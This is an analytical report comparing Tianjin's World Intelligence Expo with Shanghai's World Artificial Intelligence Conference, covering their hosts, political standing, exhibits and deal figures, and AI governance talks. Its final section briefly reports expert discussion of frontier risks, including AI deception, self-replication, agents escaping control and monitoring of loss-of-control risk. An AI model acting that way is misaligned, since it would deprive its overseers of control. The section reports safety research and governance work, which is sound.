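# Tianjin's World Intelligence Congress and Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference compared

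## The two events, their hosts and their political rank

China hosts two large artificial intelligence events whose English names are easy to mix up. Tianjin, a port and manufacturing city near Beijing, held the older one, the World Intelligence Congress (世界智能大会), seven times from 2017 to 2023. In 2024 it merged with a trade fair from Chongqing, in the southwest, to form the World Intelligence Expo (世界智能产业博览会), which alternates between the two cities. Shanghai has held the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (世界人工智能大会), or WAIC, every year since 2018. Each event combines speeches and forums with a company exhibition, and each started with central government backing.

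Chinese leaders now use Shanghai's conference to present foreign governments with their plans for governing AI, while the Tianjin and Chongqing expo is mainly an industry fair. The split is fairly recent and can be dated quite closely from who hosted each event and which leaders attended.

### Tianjin, 2017 to 2023

The first congress took place on 29 and 30 June 2017. The official website of the World Intelligence Congress names as hosts the Tianjin government and six central bodies: the state planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), the ministries for science and for industry, and the national academies of sciences and of engineering. The organisers promised to "facilitate investment and financing matchmaking". The programme had a strong local focus. Its themes included intelligent ports, industrial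 finance and the joint development of Beijing, Tianjin and neighbouring Hebei province, according to China Daily's *Intelligent technology conference welcomes change* (2017). Tianjin also planned to sign agreements at the event, including one with Ant Financial, Alibaba's financial affiliate, to build a "cash-free city", according to Xinhua's *World Intelligence Congress focuses on AI* (2017).

The congress also made national news when Wan Gang, then minister of science and technology, said there that a strategy for AI through 2030 was ready and would soon be released (China Daily, 2017). The strategy would cover building up AI capability, applying it, handling risks such as job losses, and working with other countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030*. The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New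 Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan three weeks later, on 20 July. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) dates its completion to 8 July, nine days after Wan had called it ready. Wan's announcement in Tianjin came more than a year before Shanghai held its first conference.

Business leaders also spoke at the event. According to the World Federation of Engineering Organisations (WFEO), Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, said AI could be the biggest driving force in human history over the next 30 to 50 years, and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma talked about robots taking workers' jobs.

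Later congresses kept their focus on industry. The second, in May 2018, aimed to combine AI with the "real economy", the Chinese policy term for producing goods and services as opposed to finance, as Ouyang (2018) reported in *World Intelligence Congress to push AI and real economy integration*. That December Tianjin published a three-year plan for seven AI-related industrial chains, including industrial robots and connected vehicles, according to Yang, Fan and Ouyang (2019) in *President stresses AI's role in growth*. By 2023 two more central bodies had joined the hosts, the National Radio and Television Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology. China Daily's *Spurring technological exchanges, innovations* (2023), a flattering account in a state newspaper, credited the congress with advancing the national AI strategy in Tianjin, where local governments had set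 aside nearly 10 billion yuan for some 3,000 smart-manufacturing projects. It is not known how much of that money would have been provided without the congress.

### The merger and the English names

Chongqing had held its own event, the Smart China Expo, six times when it and Tianjin combined their fairs in 2024, according to Liangjiang New Area's *2 municipalities cohost World Intelligence Expo* (2024), a notice from the Chongqing development zone where the fair takes place. The available explanations for the merger give little detail. China Daily's *每日一词* (2024), a word-of-the-day column, said it would pool the two cities' resources so that one plus one would make more than two. Tianjin hosted the merged expo in June 2024, Chongqing in September 2025 and Tianjin again in May 2026.

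In Chinese the expo has a single name. In English it is the World Intelligence Expo when Tianjin hosts and was the World Smart Industry Expo in Chongqing, as in Liangjiang New Area's *World Smart Industry Expo to open in Liangjiang* (2025). The likeliest cause is a translation habit. Both parent events had the word *zhineng* (智能) in their Chinese titles. Tianjin had always rendered it as "intelligence" and Chongqing as "smart", and each city seems to have carried on as before. Tianjin even had the English words to hand, since a "World Intelligence Expo" ran alongside the first congress in 2017. The Chinese title, on the other hand, is Chongqing's old one with "World" in place of "China International". A third version, World Intelligent Industry Expo, is the most literal, and it turns up in Exploring Tianjin's *Tianjin to Host World Intelligent Industry Expo* (2024) and again in Xinhua's *2026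 World Intelligent Industry Expo to be held in Tianjin* (2026). All three are the same event. (The old congress also went by the initials WIC, which it shared with the World Internet Conference, a different gathering.)

The merger changed the hosts as well as the name. The Tianjin government's *Tianjin to Host 2026 World Intelligence Expo* (2026) lists only the municipal governments of Tianjin and Chongqing as hosts, as did official announcements in 2024 and 2025. The eight central bodies listed for the congress in 2023 no longer appear, though the ministries may keep a lesser formal role that short English notices leave out. Their officials still attend, and speakers at the 2026 opening included vice ministers of industry and of science and the head of the National Data Administration, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

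### Shanghai since 2018

WAIC opened on 17 September 2018, hosted by the same six central bodies that had launched the Tianjin congress, with Shanghai's government in place of Tianjin's. *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), from Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (SHEITC), lists the hosts.

In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, Thome (2026) argues that the conference grew out of the 2017 national plan. In October 2017, Shanghai issued its own paper on carrying out the plan. Its action plan for 2019 to 2021 named WAIC as one of several "hub-type innovation platforms" that would attract innovation resources from around the world. In these years, Shanghai used WAIC much as Tianjin used its congress, as a yearly event to attract the companies and researchers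 needed to carry out national policy.

That changed in 2024, when the organisers added the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, a diplomatic meeting held with the conference, and the foreign ministry joined them. The Shanghai municipal government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024) reports that nine ministries and agencies worked with the city. UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development organisation, lists eight and the city, with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs first. The ministry was not on Shanghai's 2018 list or any of the lists for Tianjin. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that after six yearly editions the conference would now help to develop "an open, fair and effective governance mechanism", according to China's State Council (2024).

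### Letters and visits

Chinese leaders signal an event's standing in fairly consistent ways. A letter from President Xi Jinping, which the local party secretary may read aloud at the opening, shows approval. A visit by the premier signals higher standing, and a visit by Xi himself signals the highest.

| Year | Tianjin congress, then World Intelligence Expo | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Science minister speaks | Not yet founded |
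| 2018 | No letter known | Letter from Xi; Vice Premier Liu He speaks |
| 2019 | Letter from Xi | No letter known |
| 2020–2023 | No letter known | No letter known |
| 2024 | Letter from Xi (Tianjin) | Premier Li Qiang speaks |
| 2025 | Letter from Xi (Chongqing) | Premier Li Qiang speaks |
| 2026 | Vice ministers speak; no letter reported (Tianjin) | Xi speaks |

Until 2023 the two events had similar political rank. Shanghai's received a letter from Xi Jinping and a visit from a vice premier in its first year, and Tianjin's received a letter in its third. Xi also wrote to Chongqing's fair in 2019, as Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to 2019 Smart China Expo* (2019) reported, and again in 2023, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Smart China Expo 2023 opens in Chongqing* (2023). By letters alone, the merged expo and its Tianjin and Chongqing predecessors would rank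 ahead of WAIC, having received at least five letters to its one.

Unlike Tianjin's event, Shanghai's draws leaders in person. Li Qiang came in July 2024, for the first edition with the High-Level Meeting, and returned in 2025. Xi gave the keynote on 17 July 2026, his first appearance at the conference, as Vaid (2026) noted in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. The Tianjin expo had opened seven weeks earlier, and neither Xinhua nor Ren and Yan (2026), in *Intelligence expo sees huge turnout*, mentioned a letter from Xi. He probably didn't send one, since state media seldom leave out his letters.

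The letters are a less reliable guide. In his 2018 message to WAIC, Xi raised governance early, writing that AI brought new issues of law, security, employment and ethics that countries had to explore together. His 2019 message to Tianjin focused on growth. Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Intelligence Congress* (2019) mentions global governance once, among the things that AI affects, and the rest concerns industrial upgrading, productivity and a general wish for more cooperation. In his letter to the 2024 expo, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to World Intelligence Expo 2024* (2024), Xi again put industry first. He called for AI to merge with the real economy and to speed up "new quality productive forces", the current slogan for growth led by advanced technology, and mentioned governance only in part of one sentence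 at the end.

The 2025 letter to Chongqing does not fit the division suggested by the earlier letters, with industry for Tianjin and governance for Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025), Xi called AI "an international public good" and offered to coordinate with other countries on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Li Qiang had proposed coordination in the same three areas at WAIC a year earlier, as recorded in the ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), and Xi did so again in Shanghai in 2026. The proposal has become stock language that can be used for any AI event, so governance language in a letter is weak evidence of what Beijing wants the event to do.

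### Why the diplomacy went to Shanghai

Xi sent the expo a letter two years running, so it has the central leadership's approval, and low standing cannot explain its small diplomatic role. The cities' formal rank cannot explain it either, because Tianjin, Chongqing and Shanghai are all municipalities directly under the central government.

The local economies explain part of the difference between the events. The regional plan for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei makes Tianjin a national base for advanced manufacturing, and Li Bohu told China Daily that the first congress was a breakthrough for "Made in China 2025", the industrial upgrading programme of 2015. Chongqing builds cars and motorcycles and filled its 2026 pavilion with them, as Luo (2026) described in *2026 WIE Opens*. Shanghai's October 2017 paper built on the city's position as a centre of international finance and business. These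 differences explain the exhibits well, but the diplomacy less well. Nothing about Tianjin prevented its congress from growing into a forum for diplomacy and governance. A Singaporean minister attended the last congress there, according to PR Newswire's *The 7th World Intelligence Congress opened in Tianjin* (2023), and in 2019 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, used the congress to call for international cooperation on AI laws, ethical norms and rules, as Yang and colleagues reported.

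The evidence is much better for a difference in mandate, the job the authorities gave each event. The expo opened in June 2024 with two city governments as hosts. *World Intelligence Expo 2024 held in north China's Tianjin* (2024), by the World Intelligence Expo 2024 Organizing Committee, calls it a "professional, and market-oriented event", and China Daily's *Tianjin to hold World Intelligence Expo in June* (2024) lists wider commercial cooperation among its aims. WAIC opened two weeks later with the foreign ministry among its hosts and a meeting on global governance attached. The ministry kept this focus on governance in 2025, when its spokesperson wanted the conference to be, among other things, a "governance council", according to CGTN's *Chinese premier to attend world AI conference, meeting on global AI governance* (2025). A meeting to which the foreign ministry invites governments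 gives a premier or president a reason to attend that a trade fair does not. The timing fits, since the premier's visits began in the same year as the High-Level Meeting. The announcements of the merger and the new meeting do not mention each other, although one decision in Beijing may have led to both.

The central government clearly chose Shanghai to receive the mandate, so the mandate alone does not explain why the city was chosen. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, said in July 2026 that China had built its platform for international exchange and cooperation on the basis of WAIC, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). Premier Li Qiang had already proposed Shanghai as the possible seat of a world AI cooperation organisation, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI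 governance* (2025). The organisation, WAICO, was established there a year later.

It is harder to say why Shanghai was chosen over Tianjin, and none of these officials gave a reason. Shanghai's international business links are one plausible reason. Another is the 2018 letter, which tied WAIC to questions of law and ethics from its first day and which Li Qiang recalled at the start of his 2024 speech. Li had read the letter aloud in 2018, when he was Shanghai's party secretary. That personal connection may have helped the city's case once he became premier, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and it would not explain why Xi came in 2026.

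## Exhibitions, contests and business deals

At the Tianjin expo, companies try to sell to visiting buyers while the city tries to recruit the companies. The 2026 timetable suited both aims. The city signed investment agreements on 27 May, the day before the opening. Only trade visitors were admitted on 28 and 29 May, and the general public came on 30 and 31 May, according to TEDA's *2026 World Intelligence Expo Opens in Tianjin* (2026). TEDA is the Tianjin Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone that won several of that year's projects.

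### Halls, launches and contests

Ren and Yan reported that the organisers divided 130,000 square metres into one general area and six themed halls. The halls covered core AI technologies, embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a humanoid robot), connected vehicles, the low-altitude economy and commercial aerospace, smart manufacturing, and smart living. Most of these themes are product markets, so a buyer looking for factory robots or delivery drones can tell which hall to visit.

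Embodied AI had its own hall for the first time, with over 80 companies and nearly 150 types of robots and related products. In *从2026智博会看智能产业发展新趋势*, a Xinhua feature by 郭, 杨 and 梁 (2026), Shen Maomao, a research director at the city's industry bureau, said the separate hall reflected an industry moving from technical breakthroughs to viable business. As a city official, Shen has an interest in saying so, but some of the exhibits already had users. Galileo, a Tianjin company, showed robot dogs and said one of its machines already walks to the bank of the Hai River, takes a water sample and returns.

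The hall's centrepiece was "Robot Town", an area of about 1,700 square metres with robots from Tesla, Unitree, UBTech and others. It showed them in production, commerce, entertainment, home life and eldercare settings. In one demonstration, two robot arms cooked *jianbing guozi*, a filled street pancake, in a few minutes. The maker said the machine was already in use in hospitals and parks that need unstaffed catering around the clock, according to 环球网's *智博会里 未来已来* (2026).

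The low-altitude economy, the Chinese policy term for business using drones, flying taxis and other low-flying aircraft, shared a hall with commercial aerospace. The hall had a model of an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. According to TEDA's *Highlights of Tianjin's 2026 World Intelligence Expo* (2026), the wider programme was also to include drone performances and autonomous driving demonstrations.

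Elsewhere, local industry was prominent. Tianjin's port company demonstrated PortGPT, a model that interprets camera images of dock work. One of the company's planners told 郭 and colleagues that people previously had to watch 20 screens. Sugon, a supercomputer maker, brought a running cluster of 10,240 AI chips that took up about 100 square metres. The trade outlet 钛媒体 wrote in *2026智博会观察* (2026) that AI exhibitions used to be contests of model size and computing power, but that visitors in Tianjin most often asked what problems the technology could solve. That is a reporter's impression, though it fits the exhibits.

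The opening speeches also emphasized the use of AI in industry. Ke Jixin, a vice minister of industry, promised to advance the "AI+ manufacturing" initiative. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, backed industrial datasets, which companies need to adapt AI to their own production. He named carmaking, shipbuilding, rail transit, non-ferrous metals and petrochemicals as priorities, according to Xinhua's *World Intelligence Expo highlights AI-industry integration, global collaboration* (2026).

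Exhibitors and research bodies also released 248 technologies, products and other results at the 2026 fair, along with eight industry reports, including one on the security of AI agents. About 54 percent of the releases made their global or Chinese debut there, according to Yan (2026), in *Robot inspectors and green certificates power Tianjin's World Intelligence Expo*.

Contests held alongside the exhibition included two regular events, the International Intelligent Sports Congress and the RoboCup Asia-Pacific Tianjin Invitational, which is part of an international series of robot competitions. A new hackathon, in which teams build working prototypes within a time limit, was meant to move research towards practical use. Contests also attract students and engineers who aren't there to do business, and give the public something to watch. The city held a separate Intelligent Robot Carnival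 at the same time, which drew 80,000 people, according to Yan.

### Matching buyers and recruiting companies

Selling happens largely in arranged meetings. In its closing release, the World Intelligence Expo (2026) secretariat reported 537 delegations of professional buyers and 454 matching sessions, held between companies or between companies and government bodies. It also reported 364 cooperation agreements with an intended procurement value of about 640 million yuan, or roughly 1.8 million yuan per agreement. That value covers purchases buyers say they plan to make, not signed contracts, so some of the purchases may never happen.

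Tianjin also signed investment agreements for 85 projects on 27 May, six of them in TEDA (TEDA, 2026). Several have little to do with AI. For example, the delivery company SF agreed to set up a logistics headquarters, and another company planned to spend about 150 million yuan on a park for small manufacturers. Unitree, one of China's best-known robot makers, signed a looser agreement with the city and TEDA to cooperate on research and on uses for its robots (TEDA, 2026).

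One of the six projects is Xingluo, a start-up developing chips that connect the processors in large computing clusters, based on work from Tianjin's Tianhe supercomputing programme. The project moved quickly after the signing. On 26 July a new 500 million yuan fund agreed to invest in it, according to 天津日报's *天河智能生态基金成立暨星络互联芯片项目投资签约仪式举行* (2026). A subsidiary of the city's urban investment group led the fund and one of the city's districts helped to found it, so the expo had helped to find a project for local public money as well as attracting money from outside.

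Lenovo, the computer maker, is a larger example. Its chairman, Yang Yuanqing, said at the expo that a server line in Tianjin would start mass production in September 2026. He also announced a new agreement with the city for a second line, which would produce AI infrastructure from autumn 2027.

The first production line opened on 25 November, about two months late. Technicians were still testing it in early November, according to 翟's report for Tianjin's city radio, *（聚焦新质生产力）联想以人工智能为牵引 加速新一代信息技术产业链聚集* (2026). Lenovo invested 120 million yuan in the line, which can make 200,000 general-purpose servers and 100,000 AI servers a year. Its expected annual output is worth 30 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *年产值300亿元 联想高性能服务器产线在天津投产* (2026), which also gives the investment and capacity figures.

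On the same day, Lenovo signed a framework agreement with the bonded zone at Tianjin's port for the second line. This line will make supernodes, groups of AI chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. Lenovo plans to start investing at the end of 2026 and to begin production before the end of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *联想集团在天津投建超节点产线* (2026). Six months after the May announcement, the two sides were still signing outline terms.

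Tianjin does gain from the project, but the gain is easy to overstate. Lenovo's industrial park there produced goods worth over 15.5 billion yuan from January to October 2026, according to 快科技's *年产30万台！联想超节点服务器项目正式启动* (2026), so the new line, with an output of 30 billion yuan at full capacity, would more than double the park's output. That much output from an investment of 120 million yuan suggests assembly work, with most of the value in chips and other parts that Lenovo buys elsewhere. Construction of the first line began at the end of 2025, so the 2026 expo did not bring it to Tianjin, but gave Lenovo and the city an occasion to announce it.

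### The 2026 figures side by side

WAIC ran from 17 to 20 July 2026. Its totals come from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) and from two state newspaper reports on the closing, China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) and 证券时报's *2026世界人工智能大会闭幕 预计达成意向采购金额超200亿元* (2026). All the figures for both events appear to originate with the organisers or the host cities.

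| Measure | Tianjin expo | WAIC | What the figures count, and where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 130,000 m² | Over 100,000 m² | Exhibition space; Ren and Yan, China Daily |
| Exhibitors | Over 740 | 1,117 | Companies, plus other institutions in Tianjin; Ren and Yan, China Daily |
| Visitors | Over 182,000 (partial) | Over 400,000 | Tianjin's main venue up to Friday afternoon; WAIC's visits over the whole event; Yan, 证券时报 |
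| New products | 248, of which 54% debuts | 351 global debuts | Tianjin also counts technologies and research results; Yan, 证券时报 |
| Buyer delegations | 537 | 177 | All professional delegations in Tianjin, "major" ones at WAIC; World Intelligence Expo, China Daily |
| Intended procurement | About 640 million yuan | About 20.36 billion yuan | Planned purchases, not contracts; World Intelligence Expo, Shanghai Municipal Government |
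| Projects in the host city | 85, no total value given | 32, over 40.9 billion yuan | Investment agreements; TEDA, Shanghai Municipal Government |

Tianjin had about 30 percent more floor space than Shanghai but a third fewer exhibitors. This may be partly because cars, aircraft and industrial machinery take up a lot of room.

The visitor figures are the hardest to compare. Tianjin's count of 182,000 stops on Friday 29 May, the second trade day, so it leaves out the weekend, when the general public could come. The final total was probably well above that. But 182,000 is already a very large crowd for less than two trade days, and Yan's article appeared on 1 June, after the expo had closed, so the reported cut-off may be wrong. WAIC's figure counts visits, so someone who came on three days may be counted three times.

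The widest gap is in intended procurement, where WAIC's reported total is about 32 times Tianjin's. Tianjin reported three times as many buyer delegations, so the average is about 1.2 million yuan per delegation in Tianjin and 115 million in Shanghai. WAIC may attract much bigger customers, and the computing clusters on show there are expensive. The two organisers may also count differently. Tianjin's release links its total to agreements already reached, while the Shanghai government calls WAIC's an estimate and 证券时报 describes it as expected. WAIC's buyers almost certainly planned to spend far more, but the true ratio could be well below 32 to 1.

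Procurement is also the measure on which Tianjin compares least well. The old World Intelligence Congress publicised planned investment instead. In 2019 it reported 126 agreements worth an estimated 108 billion yuan or more, according to Xinhua's *126 agreements inked at 3rd World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin* (2019). In 2022 it reported 136 projects worth 84.9 billion yuan, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2022). Each sum is more than twice the total for WAIC's Shanghai projects in 2026. The comparison is loose, because Tianjin's projects included biomedicine and high-end equipment, while Shanghai counted only key AI projects. Still, Tianjin has long used the event to attract factories and offices, and procurement figures leave out most of that activity.

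### What WAIC adds to its fair

WAIC is a substantial trade exhibition as well as a diplomatic conference. In 2026 its floor area and number of exhibitors both grew by more than a third, according to 证券时报. On the day before the opening, 金, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *2026世界人工智能大会*, saw a real car production line that one exhibitor had moved into the hall, where robot arms welded without human workers. Ant Group, a financial technology company, showed a pharmacy in which three robots fetched medicine within 90 seconds. Officials at the main forum also promised to bring AI further into industry, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), so that message is not unique to Tianjin.

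Some exhibitors go to both events. Sugon showed its 10,240-chip cluster in Tianjin. Seven weeks later, it unveiled a 100,000-chip system in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Lenovo, which plans to make supernodes in Tianjin, displayed them at WAIC. These two examples suggest, but don't prove, that Shanghai is the better place to launch a product, even when the factory is in Tianjin.

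The two events therefore differ little in their industrial exhibits. They differ more in what Shanghai offers alongside them. In 2026, WAIC had nearly 160 forums and the diplomatic High-Level Meeting. It also launched an academic conference, which accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, a rate of about 20 percent that 金 and colleagues describe as normal for a leading international conference. At its closing ceremony, WAIC announced an international contest in embodied AI skills, so it is moving into robot competitions too.

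### Other Chinese AI shows

Tianjin also competes with events that specialise in the industries it promotes. The World Robot Conference in Beijing, held over five days in August 2026, reported 557,000 visits, more than WAIC and over twice its own 2025 total. Its contests drew 11,418 teams from 26 countries, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). It offers robot makers a much bigger specialist audience than one hall in Tianjin can.

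Shenzhen, the southern electronics centre, held its Global AI Expo two weeks before Tianjin's congress, together with a fair for AI devices. Zhou (2026) reported in *Shenzhen AI Expo draws global interest* that Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba took part and that the main exhibits included AI devices and humanoid robots. A French maker of robot cameras came to look for customers among Chinese robot companies. The exhibits overlap with those in Tianjin's embodied AI and smart living halls, but the Shenzhen event takes place much closer to consumer electronics makers.

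The Global Digital Trade Expo in Hangzhou, near Shanghai, covers all digital trade, although AI companies made up more than a third of its exhibitors in September 2026. Two weeks before it opened, officials announced 19.5 billion yuan in prearranged orders, nearly as much as WAIC's intended procurement, according to China Daily's *Artificial intelligence top draw at upcoming digital trade expo* (2026). Large totals at Chinese fairs can therefore include business that would have happened anyway. Beijing's general high-tech expo in May 2026 reported 57 projects worth 590 million yuan, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *590 Million Yuan! 28th CHITEC Concludes Successfully* (2026). Tianjin's 640 million yuan is far below WAIC's total but similar to the Beijing expo's.

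## Frontier safety and international governance talks

Frontier AI safety is work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as loss of human control or help with weapons and cyberattacks. Researchers, officials and companies discuss these risks at WAIC in public forums and private meetings, and the conference's diplomatic texts now mention them. The closest match in published accounts of the Tianjin expo is a single report on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions.

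### Official texts from Shanghai

WAIC has produced an official text on AI governance every year since the foreign ministry joined its hosts in 2024. The first was the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced at that year's opening, according to Concordia AI (2024). Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on frontier safety, holds its own forum at WAIC, so it knows the conference well but also has an interest in its success.

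The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in 2025, with 13 proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found detailed safety measures among them, including shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. It also expressed doubt that these would have much effect. The plan appeared under the conference's name, not the central government's, and it named no body to carry it out. The safety measures were also easy to miss. The summary in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) covers technology sharing, innovation-friendly policy and wider adoption, but not testing or emergencies.

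The 2026 conference ended with a Chair's Statement, which Jiemian printed in full (*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Such statements normally give the host's account of a meeting and commit nobody else. Most of this one's 15 points concern development, including jobs, data, energy, trade and help for poorer countries. Points 7 to 9 deal most directly with safety.

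Point 7, the general one, supports laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, with different rules for different levels and types of risk. It ends with the aim that AI "always remains under human control". Premier Li Qiang had said much the same at WAIC a year earlier.

Point 8 warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It says the world's leading AI companies should therefore "advance R&D with prudence", put guardrails on their models and deploy them safely. Point 9 says agents need clear limits on what they may decide and do, a way to trace their actions, and alerts when something goes wrong.

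The last two points are fairly specific about where the danger lies but less specific about what anyone must do. There is no threshold above which a model is considered too dangerous to release, and nobody is assigned to judge whether a company has been prudent. The shared testing platforms in the 2025 plan are also missing. The nearest equivalent is point 14, which calls for countries to recognise each other's standards.

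WAICO, the new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, is the most solid diplomatic result so far. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

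WAICO's main purpose is to build capacity in developing countries. Under the Chair's Statement, it will help Global South countries develop AI faster and improve their innovation, application and governance. According to China Daily, the founding agreement also refers to steering AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", which leaves room for safety work. But neither description includes any power to test models or restrict their use. Capacity-building could still help with safety indirectly if WAICO chose to direct its effort that way, because a government without AI specialists can't assess a model or respond well to an incident.

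The High-Level Meeting has had a similar emphasis. Ministers and officials from over 30 countries and international organisations met at WAIC in 2025 with risk prevention on the agenda, but Concordia AI noted that the official account focused on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The meeting produced no immediate results. Some of the conference's other governance launches that year were more practical, including a searchable map of AI rules with translations and notes. The map adds new rules within 72 to 96 hours, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025).

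### Expert forums at WAIC

At WAIC, experts discuss frontier risks in much more depth than diplomats do. Concordia AI's forum on 5 July 2024 covered safety research, testing, guidance for policymakers and international cooperation. Speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu; and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On the research panel, experts from Berkeley and three Chinese institutions agreed that current methods could not ensure that models were safe. Participants in the testing session thought existing evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc.

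Speakers differed over how much effort safety deserves. Zhang proposed that 10 percent of AI research and development go to safety and security, while Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one-third. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented its "45-degree law", under which safety should improve at about the same rate as capability. The law sets a target for results rather than spending, and the cost of meeting it is unknown.

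Proposals also differed on how countries should begin to cooperate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued for "safety in parallel", in which Chinese and American experts would first compare good practices, since their leaders might take much longer to reach an agreement. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian research centre, presented a more formal route, a framework convention in which countries agree on broad principles and negotiate detailed protocols later. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted the United Nations to set up a central AI office. Sheehan's approach would require the least from governments, but they could ignore whatever the experts learned.

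In 2025, Concordia AI held a forum again, and one of WAIC's main forums or plenary sessions focused explicitly on safety for the first time. The organiser of that session was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' national AI safety institutes. An official from the state planning agency became the first official to say publicly that CnAISDA's founders had government support. Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

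The session also released a new version of CAICT's voluntary safety commitments for companies. Five firms joined the original 17, promising among other things to set up safety teams and test their models. Concordia AI found that the wording on frontier risks was broader than before but still undefined, and that the companies described what they were doing in rather generic terms. The new version also dropped an earlier reference to agents and embodied AI, though agents were one of the main safety subjects at WAIC a year later.

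The 2025 conference also produced more technical work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It sets "red lines" that models should not cross and earlier warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. A companion report gave the results of testing 18 leading models against these limits. This work was much closer to Western developers' safety frameworks than anything in that year's official plan.

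Over 20 experts took part in Concordia AI's forum on 19 July 2026. It covered monitoring frontier risks, managing them worldwide, and handling agents that escape control, according to Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). Speakers also discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Bengio said that safeguards might not keep pace with AI's rapid gains in reasoning, programming, scientific research and autonomous action, according to Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026).

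Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, told the same newspaper that regulating AI models themselves was only part of the task. An agent combines a model with data, tools, permissions and a company's own procedures, and a fault in any of them can cause failures elsewhere. Bengio's concern points to better safeguards in the models, while Du's points to supervision of the whole system in use. These approaches are compatible, but they would give developers and the companies that deploy agents different amounts of work.

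### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The forum's most substantial release was version 2.0 of Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first version, released in late 2025, tracked cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives two reasons for the platform: developers assess their own models in different ways and without independent checks, and one-off outside tests can't show how risks change over time.

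Version 2.0 added harmful manipulation as a fifth risk, covers more than 80 models from 16 companies, and comes with a database of over 200 safety benchmarks, or standard tests. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI builds these indices itself, so they measure change by its own criteria. Still, repeated measurement by an outside group is a useful check on developers' claims, and the official texts of 2026 don't provide for any similar check.

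The platform had already been running for several months before WAIC, which gave it an audience of officials, companies and foreign researchers. The same forum released a draft report on emergency response to frontier AI risks for public comment. The draft was better suited to a conference than the platform was, because some of the people who would have to respond in an emergency were attending.

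### Tsinghua and Fudan

On 18 July 2026, the day before Concordia AI's forum, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) held a forum with several UN bodies as partners. More than 300 people attended. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that Xue Lan, the institute's dean, argued that the debate had moved from whether to govern AI to how to do it in practice. Much of the programme dealt with development. Alexander De Croo, head of the UN Development Programme, said that AI should be judged by whether it improves health care, education and farming, as well as by technical breakthroughs.

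Xue presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries, which combines the ability to develop AI with the ability to govern it. In many of them, development was ahead of governance. Zhu Xufeng, a dean at Tsinghua, launched version 1.0 of an Agent Safety Governance Framework for assessing what agents can do, classifying threats and choosing policy responses. The forum also started a safety rating programme for AI in cars.

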